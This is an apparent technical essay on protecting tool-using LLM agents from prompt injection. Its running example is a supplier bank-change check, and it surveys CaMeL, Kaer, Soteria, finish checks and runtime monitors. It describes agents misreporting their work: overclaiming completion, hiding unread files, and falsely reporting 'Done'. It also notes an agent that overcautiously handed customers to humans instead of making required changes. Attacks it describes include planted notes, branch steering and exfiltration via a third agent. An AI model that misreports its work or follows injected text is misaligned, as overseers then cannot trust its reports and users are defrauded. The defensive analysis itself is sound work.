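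## Letting a program instead of the model run the plan

The supplier agent can skip the register check because a model that has read the email decides what happens next. An operator can give that decision to ordinary code instead. A planning model then sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the email, and writes the whole plan as a program. For the supplier case, the program might look like this:

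```
email     = read_request(request_id)
account   = reader("Which new account number does this give?", email)
record    = fetch_supplier(supplier_id)
invoices  = fetch_invoices(supplier_id)
match     = query_register(record.name, account)
confirmed = call_contact(record.phone, account)
if record.active and not invoices.disputed and match and confirmed:
    answer("approve", account)
else:
    answer("refer to a person", account)
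```

Here `reader` is a second language model that answers questions about a text and has no tools. The two identifiers come from the user's request, and the register query and the telephone call each return true or false.

The interpreter is the software that executes the program. When it runs the first line, it stores the whole email, including the note that verification has been completed, in the variable `email`. It then runs the second line because that line comes next. Only `reader` reads the note, and it can only return a value for `account`. If the note causes `reader` to return the wrong account number, the program checks that number, but it still fetches the record, queries the register and telephones the contact.

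The program returns the account number it checked along with its decision, because a bare "approve" could still lead to a fraudulent payment. If the note gets `reader` to return the supplier's existing account number instead of the new one in the email, every check passes. A clerk who sees only "approve" could then copy the new number from the email and pay the fraudster.

### How CaMeL runs such a program

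The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's proposal to split an agent into a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a run has four parts:

1. The privileged model receives the user's instruction and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program.
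2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. Where the program needs a text interpreted, the interpreter passes it to the quarantined model, which has no access to privileged tools. The answer becomes another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps track of which data each value came from, and checks this record against a security policy before every tool call.

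The policy covers mistakes that the order of the steps can't prevent. If the planner took the telephone number from the email, the program would call it and the fraudster would answer. A rule that accepts only numbers from the supplier record would block that call.

Such rules are hard to write well. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses CaMeL's rule for sending money in the AgentDojo benchmark, which requires the recipient to come from the user. The rule would stop an agent from paying a bill whose recipient appears only in the invoice. But if a user asked the agent to pay a friend back for flowers, the rule would allow the payment even if a malicious web page had inflated the price.

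CaMeL uses a restricted subset of Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing it with a purpose-built language that has bounded loops and simple conditions. One reason is that exceptions make a Python program's control flow hard to analyse. If the planner put all the supplier checks inside one error handler, a timeout at the register would skip the telephone call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems in which agents call other agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in 0.0% with a version that also protects the messages between agents.

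The difference between the last two figures is tiny, but running CaMeL separately in each agent leaves a vulnerability. An orchestrator's program can insert a summary of untrusted text into the instruction it sends to another agent. That agent treats the instruction as coming from its user, so its planner reads the untrusted text before writing a program. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents' programs didn't change, but the third agent's program gained a line that emailed the data to an outsider.

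In the supplier case, an orchestrator might forward a summary of the email to a vetting agent, whose planner could then write a program without any checks. The proposed solution sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. This lowered task success, though only modestly with the strongest models.

### What the program counter guarantees

PlanTERS, the formal framework that Dongol uses to study prompt injection, makes the argument about skipped lines exact. A plan is a finite list of commands, and a number, the program counter pc, selects the next one. When the agent reads an untrusted text v into a variable x, the memory changes but the counter always goes up by one:

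(pc, mem) → (pc + 1, mem[x ↦ v]),

where mem[x ↦ v] is the memory with v stored in x. The counter can depend on the memory only at a conditional jump, which goes to one command if a condition on the memory holds and to another if it doesn't. Two runs with different emails therefore go through the same commands until they reach a conditional jump. In the supplier program, every check comes before the first one. Dongol's language is simpler than this program, since its tool calls return only whether the runtime monitor allowed them, but the same reasoning applies.

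The guarantee depends on Dongol's assumption that the interpreter is trusted. The theorems cover only leaks, not whether the agent completes its task or whether the planner wrote a correct plan, so an agent whose plan omits the register check could still satisfy them.

The counter can also move past a command that had no effect. In some of Dongol's agents, the model can insert a call between two planned steps. The counter doesn't advance for this call, so the plan is delayed but no step is skipped. But if the monitor allows only one outgoing message per run, the inserted call can use up that allowance. The monitor then denies the planned message, the program records a failure, and the counter advances.

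A model that kept inserting calls could delay the next step forever, and Dongol's theorem for endless runs assumes that this doesn't happen. CaMeL's quarantined model can't insert calls this way, but planned calls can still fail for ordinary reasons. A program should therefore count a check as passed only if the tool explicitly reports success.

### When a model still carries out the plan

Del Rosario and colleagues allow the executor to be a ReAct agent, in which case fixing the plan in advance doesn't enforce it. The attacker can't change the plan's wording, but an agent that receives the whole plan as text can still give its final answer after step 1. If code hands each step to a separate ReAct agent, the code guarantees that every agent starts, but any of them can still finish without doing its step.

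Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the executor only the tools it needs for the current step. This stops an agent from sending an email when it should be adding up costs, but it doesn't help when the agent makes no tool call at all.

Some defences plan in isolation but only compare the agent's actions with the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares each action an agent attempts with a set of actions from a planner that never sees retrieved text. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict which tools it will plausibly need at its next step, and uses that prediction as the reference instead of a fixed list of permitted tools. These comparisons may catch an unexpected payment, but if the agent answers early, there might be no tool call to compare.

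### Steering the program into a short branch

The supplier program completes every check before it branches. A planner that wanted to save time might have added these lines after the second one:

```
if reader("Has the bank already confirmed this account?", email):
    answer("approve", account)
```

With this program, the note only has to make `reader` answer yes. The interpreter then follows the program exactly, and the agent approves the account without running the checks. More sensible conditions can fail in the same way. Suppose the register returned a name instead of true or false, and `reader` had to decide whether it matched the name in the email. A supplier can't edit the register, but text in the email could still make the model answer wrongly.

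A fixed program gives an agent control-flow integrity, which means that the agent follows only paths the planner wrote. Untrusted data can still influence which of those paths the agent takes, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The programs for these agents have to query a model, for example to check whether a cookie banner is visible. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The program has a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's site.

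*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) tested this on STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks in nine domains. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a ReAct agent and 89.5% against an agent with a fixed program and a quarantined model. The program made little difference because most attacks worked through branches and values that it already allowed.

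The COBRA defence has the planner attach limits to each branch before the run, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values a request may contain. Separate software checks every outgoing web request and tool call against the limits of the current branch. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA. It kept 97% of the undefended program's success rate on ordinary tasks, with four false alarms in 138 cases.

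An attack on STEER-Bench succeeds when a forbidden request gets through. A branch that ends the run sends no request, so the results give little evidence about early finishes. COBRA might still block a false approval if approving an account required a request to the payment system and the planner had specified that evidence for the approval must come from the register.

Checking where data came from can miss the influence of a branch. In one of Dongol's examples, a program asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are harmless constants, so a check on their origin allows them, but the choice between them can reveal private information. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol notes that this mode is designed to close the channel but leaves the analysis to future work. In the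 supplier case, such labels could let a policy reject any approval that depended on a model's reading of the email.

A simpler protection is to require every path to an approval to pass through all the steps that an approval requires, and to let early exits lead only to a rejection or a referral. The program exists before the agent reads anything, so software can check this in advance. Compilers routinely do the same analysis, in which one line "dominates" another if every path from the start to the second line passes through the first. The short branch above would fail the check because it reaches an approval without the register query. In a program that passed, a corrupted answer could still turn a mismatch into a match, but it couldn't make the run skip the query.

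### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

The main objection to fixed plans is that the right steps for many tasks, unlike supplier vetting, depend on what the agent finds along the way. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that must plot last week's sales after the billing service has moved to a new address. A fixed program may repeat the failing call and never finish. A coding agent also can't plan its repairs in detail until it sees which tests fail.

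Xiang and colleagues argue that current benchmarks make fixed plans look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its security policy, so a system that failed all six could still complete 94% of the tasks.

One solution is to write programs with more branches. For AgentDojo, CaMeL's programs average 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches. Foerster and colleagues had their planner prepare for common obstacles on a computer screen, such as cookie banners and failed clicks, and its programs averaged 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the strongest models' performance, although some smaller open models improved by up to 19%.

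Zingrillo and colleagues write five programs for the same request and merge them, which takes six planning calls before the agent does anything. Extra branches help with foreseeable failures, such as a register outage. They can't cover every error that might arise during debugging, and each branch gives an attacker another place to steer the program.

### Replanning without reading the agents' reports

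Another solution is to revise the plan during the run without showing the planner any untrusted text. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) do this in *Kaer*, a system in which a trusted orchestrator runs a plan of subtasks for different agents. When an agent fails, it has to report why by choosing from a fixed list of conditions, such as "information not found" or "endpoint access denied", and the planner sees only the conditions it chose. The list has 13 conditions, so an agent can send at most 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations.

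The planner then repairs the plan with seven permitted operations. It can rerun, add or remove a subtask, change a subtask's instructions, permissions or agent, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. It can't alter completed work. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if every agent has the permissions it needs and every result goes to an agent that may receive it.

To test Kaer, the researchers built a benchmark of 14 tasks that require replanning. They made one agent malicious and gave it 14 goals. One was forced early termination, in which the agent falsely claimed that the task was already complete. This attack succeeded if the run ended at once with a wrong answer while planned steps remained. Another was silent omission, in which the agent skipped its own work and reported "Done".

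They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every agent's reply before it chooses the next step, and with ControlValve. ControlValve uses the same orchestrator but adds a fixed set of permitted agent sequences and rules about what each agent may be told to do. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows how often each system completed its tasks when no agent was malicious.

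| System | Early termination succeeded | Silent omission succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 70% | 0% | 91.4% |
| ControlValve without its rules | 31% | 8% | 75.7% |
| ControlValve | 59% | 17% | 54.3% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 0% | 31% | 74.3% |
| Kaer | 0% | 34% | 64.3% |

The experiments by Bappy and colleagues and by Fei and colleagues lack this direct comparison. When both orchestrators used the same model, a false completion signal usually stopped the one that read it and never stopped the one that worked through its plan in code. The test was limited to at most 70 trials per system for each goal, so a true success rate of around 4% against Kaer could still have produced no successes. It also assumed an attacker who controlled an entire agent, which is harder to achieve than planting a note in an email.

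Early termination also never succeeded against the version of Kaer with free-text reports, even though its planner reads whatever a failed agent writes. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from the orchestrator, which moves to the next subtask without reading the last result. The fixed list of conditions was much more useful against other attacks. Over all 14 goals, attacks succeeded in about 24% of trials with free text and 8% with the list.

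ControlValve did badly because its rules check the instructions sent to agents, and ending a run early doesn't involve sending one. Adding the rules even increased early termination, possibly because they blocked so many legitimate steps that the orchestrator became more likely to stop.

Kaer's orchestrator ignores what agents write, so an agent can't end the task early by claiming it is finished. This also means the orchestrator can't detect when an agent silently does nothing. In a test where the malicious agent always reported success, adding a model to check each result raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6% to 96.8%. That model has to read untrusted output, so part of the defence again depends on a model's judgement.

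Kaer's planner can also remove a check. If the agent querying the register keeps reporting that its instructions are wrong, Kaer suggests removing the subtask as one possible repair. The orchestrator's conditions cover permissions and data flow, and none requires a particular subtask to stay in the plan. An operator could add a condition that the plan must include the steps required for an approval. An attack that tried to get a later agent dropped from the plan never succeeded against Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the orchestrator had no rule against it.

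Kaer's completion rate was 27 percentage points lower than Magentic-One's with GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 points lower with GPT-5.6 Terra and 43 points lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Sol, Kaer completed 92% of the tasks in which a tool or agent had failed, compared with 96% for Magentic-One, but only 55% of those in which the agents had to discover where the data was, compared with 100%. An agent that learns where the missing data is can't pass the location on, because none of the listed conditions can include it.

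These tasks were chosen because they need replanning, so the losses would probably be smaller in ordinary use. If Kaer lost 27 points on tasks that need replanning and nothing on the rest, it would lose less than 2 points on a mix of tasks like AgentDojo's and about 14 points if half the tasks needed replanning.

### Letting a model or a person approve changes

A less strict design lets the agent depart from its plan if the change passes a check. In *DRIFT*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), a planner uses the user's request to list the expected tool calls and the values they may contain. The agent may make an unplanned call if it only reads data. If the call would change data or contact a third party, a model judges whether it fits the user's request. If it doesn't fit, the system asks the user. Another model checks each tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the user's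 request.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 1.4%. Its task success was 18.9% higher than CaMeL's without an attack and 15.5% higher under attack. CaMeL's disadvantage may be smaller with current models, which are much better at writing programs. DRIFT also needs a model to inspect every tool result, which adds five model calls for the five checks in the supplier plan.

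DRIFT is less suited to stopping an agent from finishing early, because it checks the plan only when the agent requests a tool. The model that cleans tool results looks for instructions, so it might also miss a completion signal.

Xiang and colleagues doubt that code alone can judge every change to a plan. A program can't easily tell whether a new billing address is a legitimate replacement or an attacker's server. They propose letting a model decide, but showing it only a structured record of the proposed change and never the text that prompted it. In the supplier case, the model would see a request to delete the register check, but not the note's claim that someone had already done the check. They haven't tested this, and an attacker who can influence the proposed change could still mislead the model.

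A person can decide the cases that remain ambiguous, but asking too often defeats the purpose of an agent. The wording of the approval also matters. Dongol shows that if a user approves the use of a tool, an injected call can use up that approval before the planned call does. If the user approves the exact message instead, the agent can send only that message.

Li and colleagues and Mallick and colleagues both involve the user when an agent tries to do more than the plan or policy allows, but neither design requires permission for the agent to do less. For the supplier agent, removing the register check should require at least as much authority as adding a payment, and the person who decides should see whether the reason for removing it came from the runtime's log or from the email.

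## Blocking the final answer until required steps are done

Many operators will want an agent that chooses its own next action, because they can't foresee every step of its tasks. They can still use a runtime monitor, trusted software that sits between the model and its tools and allows or denies each action the model requests. For the supplier agent, the monitor would have to block an approval when the log contains no register query and no call to the contact on file. Several published monitors can't do this because they check only the actions an agent attempts.

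### Monitors that check only attempted actions

*PlanGuard* compares each attempted call with S, the set of calls and parameters that its isolated planner expects:

- if S contains exactly this call, the call goes ahead;
- if S doesn't contain the tool at all, the software blocks the call;
- if S contains the tool with different parameters, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

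On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks that try to trigger unauthorised tool calls, this cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. The starting rate was unusually high because the researchers had instructed the agent to obey any command in a tool's output. The second model mainly prevents false alarms. Adding it lowered the software's false alarm rate on harmless cases from 27% in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other to about 1.5% overall.

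The software has nothing to block when an approval comes early, and even a run with no calls would pass. The 0% also provides no evidence about skipped checks, because an attack on this benchmark succeeds only if a malicious call appears in the run.

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the run in more detail but has the same gap. It turns the run into a graph of prompts, tool calls, parameters and results, and uses a model to infer which earlier text influenced each call. Software then labels each part of the graph by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and stops the run if, for example, untrusted data would reach a trusted destination. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while task success fell from 73% to 72%.

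The graph has no node for ending the run, so none of the rules can apply to that decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is why AgentArmor can't handle denial-of-service attacks, and they plan to add an "end" action. That alone wouldn't protect the supplier agent. AgentArmor might then detect that the supplier's email influenced an approval, but the email influences every legitimate approval too, because it contains the new account number. The monitor also needs a list of the checks an approval requires.

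### What a blocking monitor can enforce

Research on program monitors distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property means that nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates it, some finite beginning of that run already violates it, and no continuation can undo the violation. A liveness property means that something eventually happens, so any finite run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it.

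"The agent never approves an account before querying the register" is a safety property, while "the agent queries the register" is a liveness property, because the agent could still make the query no matter how long it has gone without doing so.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a monitor observes only the steps taken so far. It can't halt the supplier agent for failing to query the register, since the query might be the next action, but it can halt the agent when it tries to approve an account before making that query.

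Schneider also points out that halting more runs than necessary never breaks a safety property, so here too an operator has to measure completed work separately.

Stronger monitors can hold actions back or insert actions of their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models these monitors as edit automata and proves that they can enforce some liveness properties. In one example, a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor makes the program's actions appear to the program to take effect, but withholds them until it performs the audit, then releases them all.

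This monitor doesn't make the program perform the audit. If the program never performs one, none of its actions takes effect, so the observable run is empty. Ligatti and colleagues therefore have to count an empty run as valid.

The supplier agent needs a simpler version of this monitor that withholds only the approval. The argument for what it can and can't achieve is as follows:

1. The runtime logs each completed step and can withhold the final answer.
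2. An approval issued before steps 4 and 5 breaks the rule at that moment, and later checks can't change the fact that it came too early.
3. By withholding the approval until the log contains both steps, the runtime can therefore enforce "no approval before steps 4 and 5".
4. Withholding an answer doesn't force the model to request another action.
5. Blocking therefore can't guarantee that steps 4 and 5 will happen. The runtime has to run them itself or end the run with an explicit failure.

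The runtime could query the register itself, using the name in the supplier record and the account number in the request. But it may not be able to run every step. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an action that needs a secret key the monitor doesn't have. A telephone call that only an employee can make is similar. Even a step the runtime can run may fail, so the design needs an explicit failure result anyway.

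*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between actions a monitor can prevent and actions it can only observe. If the runtime displays the model's reply word by word, it can only observe the final answer, because the clerk may have read the approval before any check runs. If the agent also has a tool that changes the supplier's bank details directly, it can do the damage without giving a final answer, so the runtime has to apply the same rule to that tool.

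### A finish check for the supplier agent

A finish check is a test outside the model that must pass before a final-answer call takes effect. In this version, the agent can approve the account or refer the request to a person:

```
refusals = 0

on final_answer(decision, account):
    missing = required_steps(decision) - passed_steps(log, account)
    if missing is empty:
        return (decision, account, "checks complete")
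    refusals = refusals + 1
    if refusals == 3:
        return ("refer to a person", account, "unverified", missing)
    add_to_context("Answer refused. Missing steps:", missing)
    continue the agent loop
```

The operator writes `required_steps` before the run, and the model can't change it. An approval requires steps 1 to 5, while a referral requires none. The function `passed_steps` uses the runtime's log to find the steps that returned usable results in the right order. A check must also have run for this account number and returned a result that permits an approval, so a call doesn't count if the contact denies having asked for the change.

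Suppose the agent reads the email, fetches the supplier record and then believes the note that verification has been completed:

| What the agent does | Steps missing | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to approve after step 2 | invoices, register, contact | refuses and names the three steps |
| Fetches the invoices, queries the register and tries again | contact | refuses and names the remaining step |
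| Tries again without calling the contact | contact | refers the request to a person, marked unverified |

If the agent had called the contact before its third attempt and the contact had confirmed the change, the approval would have gone through. The note may still lead the model to treat the work as done, but it no longer determines whether the company changes the account.

Every way of ending the run has to go through the check, so the runtime must treat a reply without a tool call as an attempt to answer. A run that reaches its turn limit must return an unverified result. The clerk should receive the decision from the returned values, not from the model's accompanying text, because the model could otherwise choose a referral, which requires no checks, and write in its explanation that the account is approved.

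Some coding agents let operators add such a check as a stop hook, a program that the runtime calls when the model tries to finish and that can send the agent back to work. A stop hook counts as a finish check here if it searches the runtime's log for the register query, but not if it uses another model to assess whether the conversation looks complete.

### When the agent can't pass the check

A finish check can trap the agent in a loop. If the bank register is down all day, no approval can pass, and an agent that keeps trying will use up its budget. Attackers who want to waste an operator's money, as in the LoopTrap experiments, could provoke such a loop.

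The limit of three refusals prevents this. Schneider notes that a fixed maximum wait for a shared resource is a safety property, while a promise that nobody will wait forever is not. Likewise, halting the agent can't ensure that it eventually finishes its checks, but the runtime can ensure that it refuses at most three answers. An agent that never tries to answer won't reach this limit, so the usual cap on turns is still necessary.

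The limit on refusals should affect few honest requests if the agent usually completes the missing checks after being refused. Suppose it does so 80% of the time after each refusal. Out of 100 runs with a premature approval, 20 would lead to a second refusal and 4 to a third, which ends the run. Without the finish check, all 100 would have produced unsupported approvals. Under attack, more runs could reach the third refusal, because the note that led to the first premature approval is still there when the agent tries again.

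Three attempts may be too few for an agent that completes one check after each refusal. The runtime could reset the counter whenever the list of missing steps gets shorter. The run would still end, because an approval requires only five steps and the counter could therefore reset at most four times for a given account number.

An attacker can still cause delays. If the attacker's note stops the agent from calling the contact, the request goes to the clerk, who has to make the call. A delay does much less harm than a payment to the wrong account, but the harm could grow if many requests arrive unverified and the clerk starts approving them out of habit. Listing the missing steps in the result at least shows the clerk what still has to be checked.

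### How Soteria combines a plan with a monitor

The finish check protects one answer in one procedure. Soteria, a system by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, applies rules to every tool call and also verifies the agent's plan before it acts. The operator's policy takes the form of logical formulas about the log. A language model drafts them from the written policy, and people then correct them. A formula for the supplier agent might be

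∀c : Approve. ∃c′ : QueryRegister. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.account = c.account ∧ c′.result = true,

where ≺ means "came before". It requires every approval to follow a successful register query for the same account.

The agent writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a graph of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call. A transition may also have a guard, which is a condition on earlier results that must hold before the agent can take that transition. Every path ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent can't safely proceed.

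Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria uses an automatic program verifier called Dafny to check three things:

- every call meets the conditions that the tool sets for its inputs;
- the plan can't get stuck before it reaches an ending;
- no path through the plan breaks a policy formula.

In one example, an airline allows cancellation only if the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights. One plan looks up the reservation, checks when the passenger booked it and then cancels it. The plan fails verification because no path checks whether the passenger has flown. The planner receives the error and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the plan that came closest to passing.

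Verification covers every path through the plan, including actions that haven't happened yet, which a monitor of the kind Schneider studied can't observe. Soteria can therefore reject a plan that writes a file but never reads it back to check the contents. However, the proof applies to the plan, and a model may still depart from it.

Soteria has two modes. In advisory mode, the model sees a list of the remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive, but it may propose a call to any tool. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the log and evaluates the formulas. If the call would break one, the monitor blocks it and explains why, and the model can look for another route in the plan. When the task ends, a further check looks for unmet obligations, such as a file that the agent wrote but never read back. He et al. don't specify what happens if the agent fails this check.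 A finish check would reject the answer and report which file still has to be read.

The strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits at its current state. If a call times out, the plan stays in that state, so the agent can't move on as if the check had succeeded. If the model replies with text before the plan is finished, the runtime prompts it to continue. This should prevent an early reply from ending the run. However, the reply still goes into the output history, and an operator would have to keep the clerk from acting on it. The strict mode also blocks some useful calls. For example, an agent about to cancel one reservation can't look up another that the customer has asked about.

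### What the Soteria experiments show

He and colleagues tested Soteria in its advisory mode with four models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls. No run broke a policy formula, so conformance was 100% for every model on every benchmark. Without Soteria, the highest conformance was 93%, even with other monitors.

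The perfect score largely follows from the design, because the monitor blocked calls using the same formulas the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The 100% score therefore shows that the monitor enforced its rules, but not that the rules covered everything in the written policies.

An ablation on the airline tasks is more informative. The researchers ran it with two models, adding Soteria's components one at a time. A run succeeded only if it completed the task without breaking any formula. Sub-plans are ready-made, verified procedures, such as a cancellation, that the planner can combine.

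| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: no violations | GPT-5.4-mini: successful | Gemini 3 Flash: no violations | Gemini 3 Flash: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan made little difference until the monitor blocked departures from the rules. Agents with formally verified plans still broke the rules in 20% and 42% of tasks. Bad plans probably don't explain many of these violations, since 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans with sub-plans passed verification in a related test. This agrees with the results for plain-language plans, because the model reads even a verified plan as text.

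The effect on task completion was more mixed. Soteria helped most in retail, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of tasks without a monitor and 90.4% with Soteria. Without the monitor, the agent often stopped early out of caution. In 23 tasks, it handed the customer to a human employee instead of making the required change. In one, it had already identified the customer, the order and the product. The plan told the agent which change to make and when, so it may prevent some ordinary early stops as well as rule violations.

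On Toolathlon, two of the four models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of tasks out of 43.

| Model | Completed without a monitor | Of these, without a violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

He et al. conclude that safety and utility need not conflict, but on Toolathlon this holds only if a task completed with a violation counts as a failure. Some of the violations may have been harmless. For example, one formula requires the agent to list the directory before it writes a file, so an agent that wrote a correct file without listing the directory first would fail. Each model also attempted each task only once, so differences of three or five tasks could partly be chance.

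Planning also made the service tasks more expensive, because Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On the airline tasks, the average cost per task rose from about 3 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Opus. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there the cost with Opus fell from 97 to 43 cents per attempt. Since Opus also completed fewer tasks, the cost per completed task fell by a smaller proportion, from about $3.20 to $2.30. The monitor added almost nothing to the cost because it compares log entries and never calls a model. Writing and checking the formulas took a few hours for each benchmark.

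An operator might get much of the benefit from a monitor alone. He and colleagues translated their formulas for AgentSpec, an earlier monitor whose rules consist of a triggering action and conditions. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% successful tasks and Soteria 50.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria had only three planning retries in these runs, compared with eight in the main experiment. AgentSpec let through an average of 4.4 violations per run, possibly because its format can't express every formula. He and colleagues say that another monitor, Agent-C, supports rules about order and data flow, but they didn't include it in the comparison.

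None of these experiments tested planted text. The monitor's decisions depend only on the logged calls and the formulas, so an injected note shouldn't be able to make it allow a forbidden call. The note could still stop the agent from finishing its work. All 98 formulas restrict calls that the agent makes, and only two of them, both about reading files back, require an action afterwards, so an agent that makes no calls satisfies all 98. If a note led the airline agent to tell a customer that it had cancelled his flight without making any calls, the run would count as fully conformant.

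Some of the formulas do restrict one way of giving up. In retail, an agent that has identified a customer must look up at least one order before handing the customer to a human employee. This is a small finish check, but an agent that hands the customer over without identifying him first breaks no rule. For the supplier agent, the requirement must apply to every approval, whatever the agent has done before. If the agent can approve an account only through a tool call, a monitor like Soteria's can enforce this with the register formula and a similar one for each of the other checks. If the approval is ordinary text, the runtime needs the finish check.

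## Telling a step that was done from a step that was only reported

The supplier agent's finish check compares the steps an approval requires with the steps that have passed. If the agent itself supplies the list of passed steps, a note that misleads the agent will also get past the check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's plan, its report and the log of its tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report as text, while the log lists the calls it actually made.

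### Four states of one telephone call

Step 5 of the supplier plan is to call the contact on file. When the agent tries to approve the new account, this step can be in one of four states: the agent never called; it called the number in the email, and the fraudster confirmed the change; it called the number on file and got no answer; or it called the number on file, and the supplier confirmed the change. The step should count as passed only in the last state.

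The table shows what different sources could say about the step if the agent believes the fraudster's note.

| Source | Never called | Called the number in the email | Right number, no answer | Right number, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's to-do list | completed | completed | completed | completed |
| Another agent's report | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
| Log with tool names only | no call | call | call | call |
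| Log with arguments and results | no call | wrong number | no answer | confirmed |
| Test of who owns the account | owner | owner | owner | owner |

An honest and careful agent would fill in the first two rows correctly, but the finish check is for runs in which the agent is wrong. A log of tool names catches only the missing call. The test in the last row would expose the fraud, but if the supplier is genuine, it gives the same result whether or not anyone called.

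### How reliable are agents' own reports?

Agents often report work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review tasks covering many files, such as a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent received at least one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of these runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

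In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents. More runs then covered every file, but the reports did not improve. When a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. An orchestrator that accepts the final report as proof of completion would therefore usually miss an incomplete review.

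Reports from ordinary use have similar problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents admitted to after a user challenged them, 69% overstated the task's success.

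An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. A finish check can therefore reasonably accept the agent's word that a step failed but require evidence that it succeeded. If planted text causes a false admission of failure, the company loses time but doesn't pay the fraudster.

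### When to test the result instead

For some tasks, a test of the result is better evidence than a log. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent changed the code that sets up a database and reported that the necessary tables would now exist. But the new routine discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment, and the user saw the same errors after restarting the server. A log would have shown that the agent made the edit, but running the program would have exposed the problem.

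*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures false success by comparing an agent's claim of completion with the final state of a simulated environment. In two groups of customer service tasks, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the failed runs. In a third group, they did so in only 3%.

Testing the result is enough when the user wants a particular state, such as a working database, and doesn't mind how the agent reaches it. But in the supplier task, the company wants someone to check the request before the account changes. The company also has no simple test of whether an approval was right, or it wouldn't need the vetting procedure. It therefore needs a record of the steps.

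### What a completion record must hold

Each field in the record excludes some way of counting a step that shouldn't count:

- The tool shows that the agent made a telephone call at all.
- The arguments show which number it called and which bank account it asked about.
- The result separates a confirmation from a refusal, a busy line or a timeout.
- The time shows that the call came after the agent had fetched the supplier record, and that it wasn't a call about last year's change.
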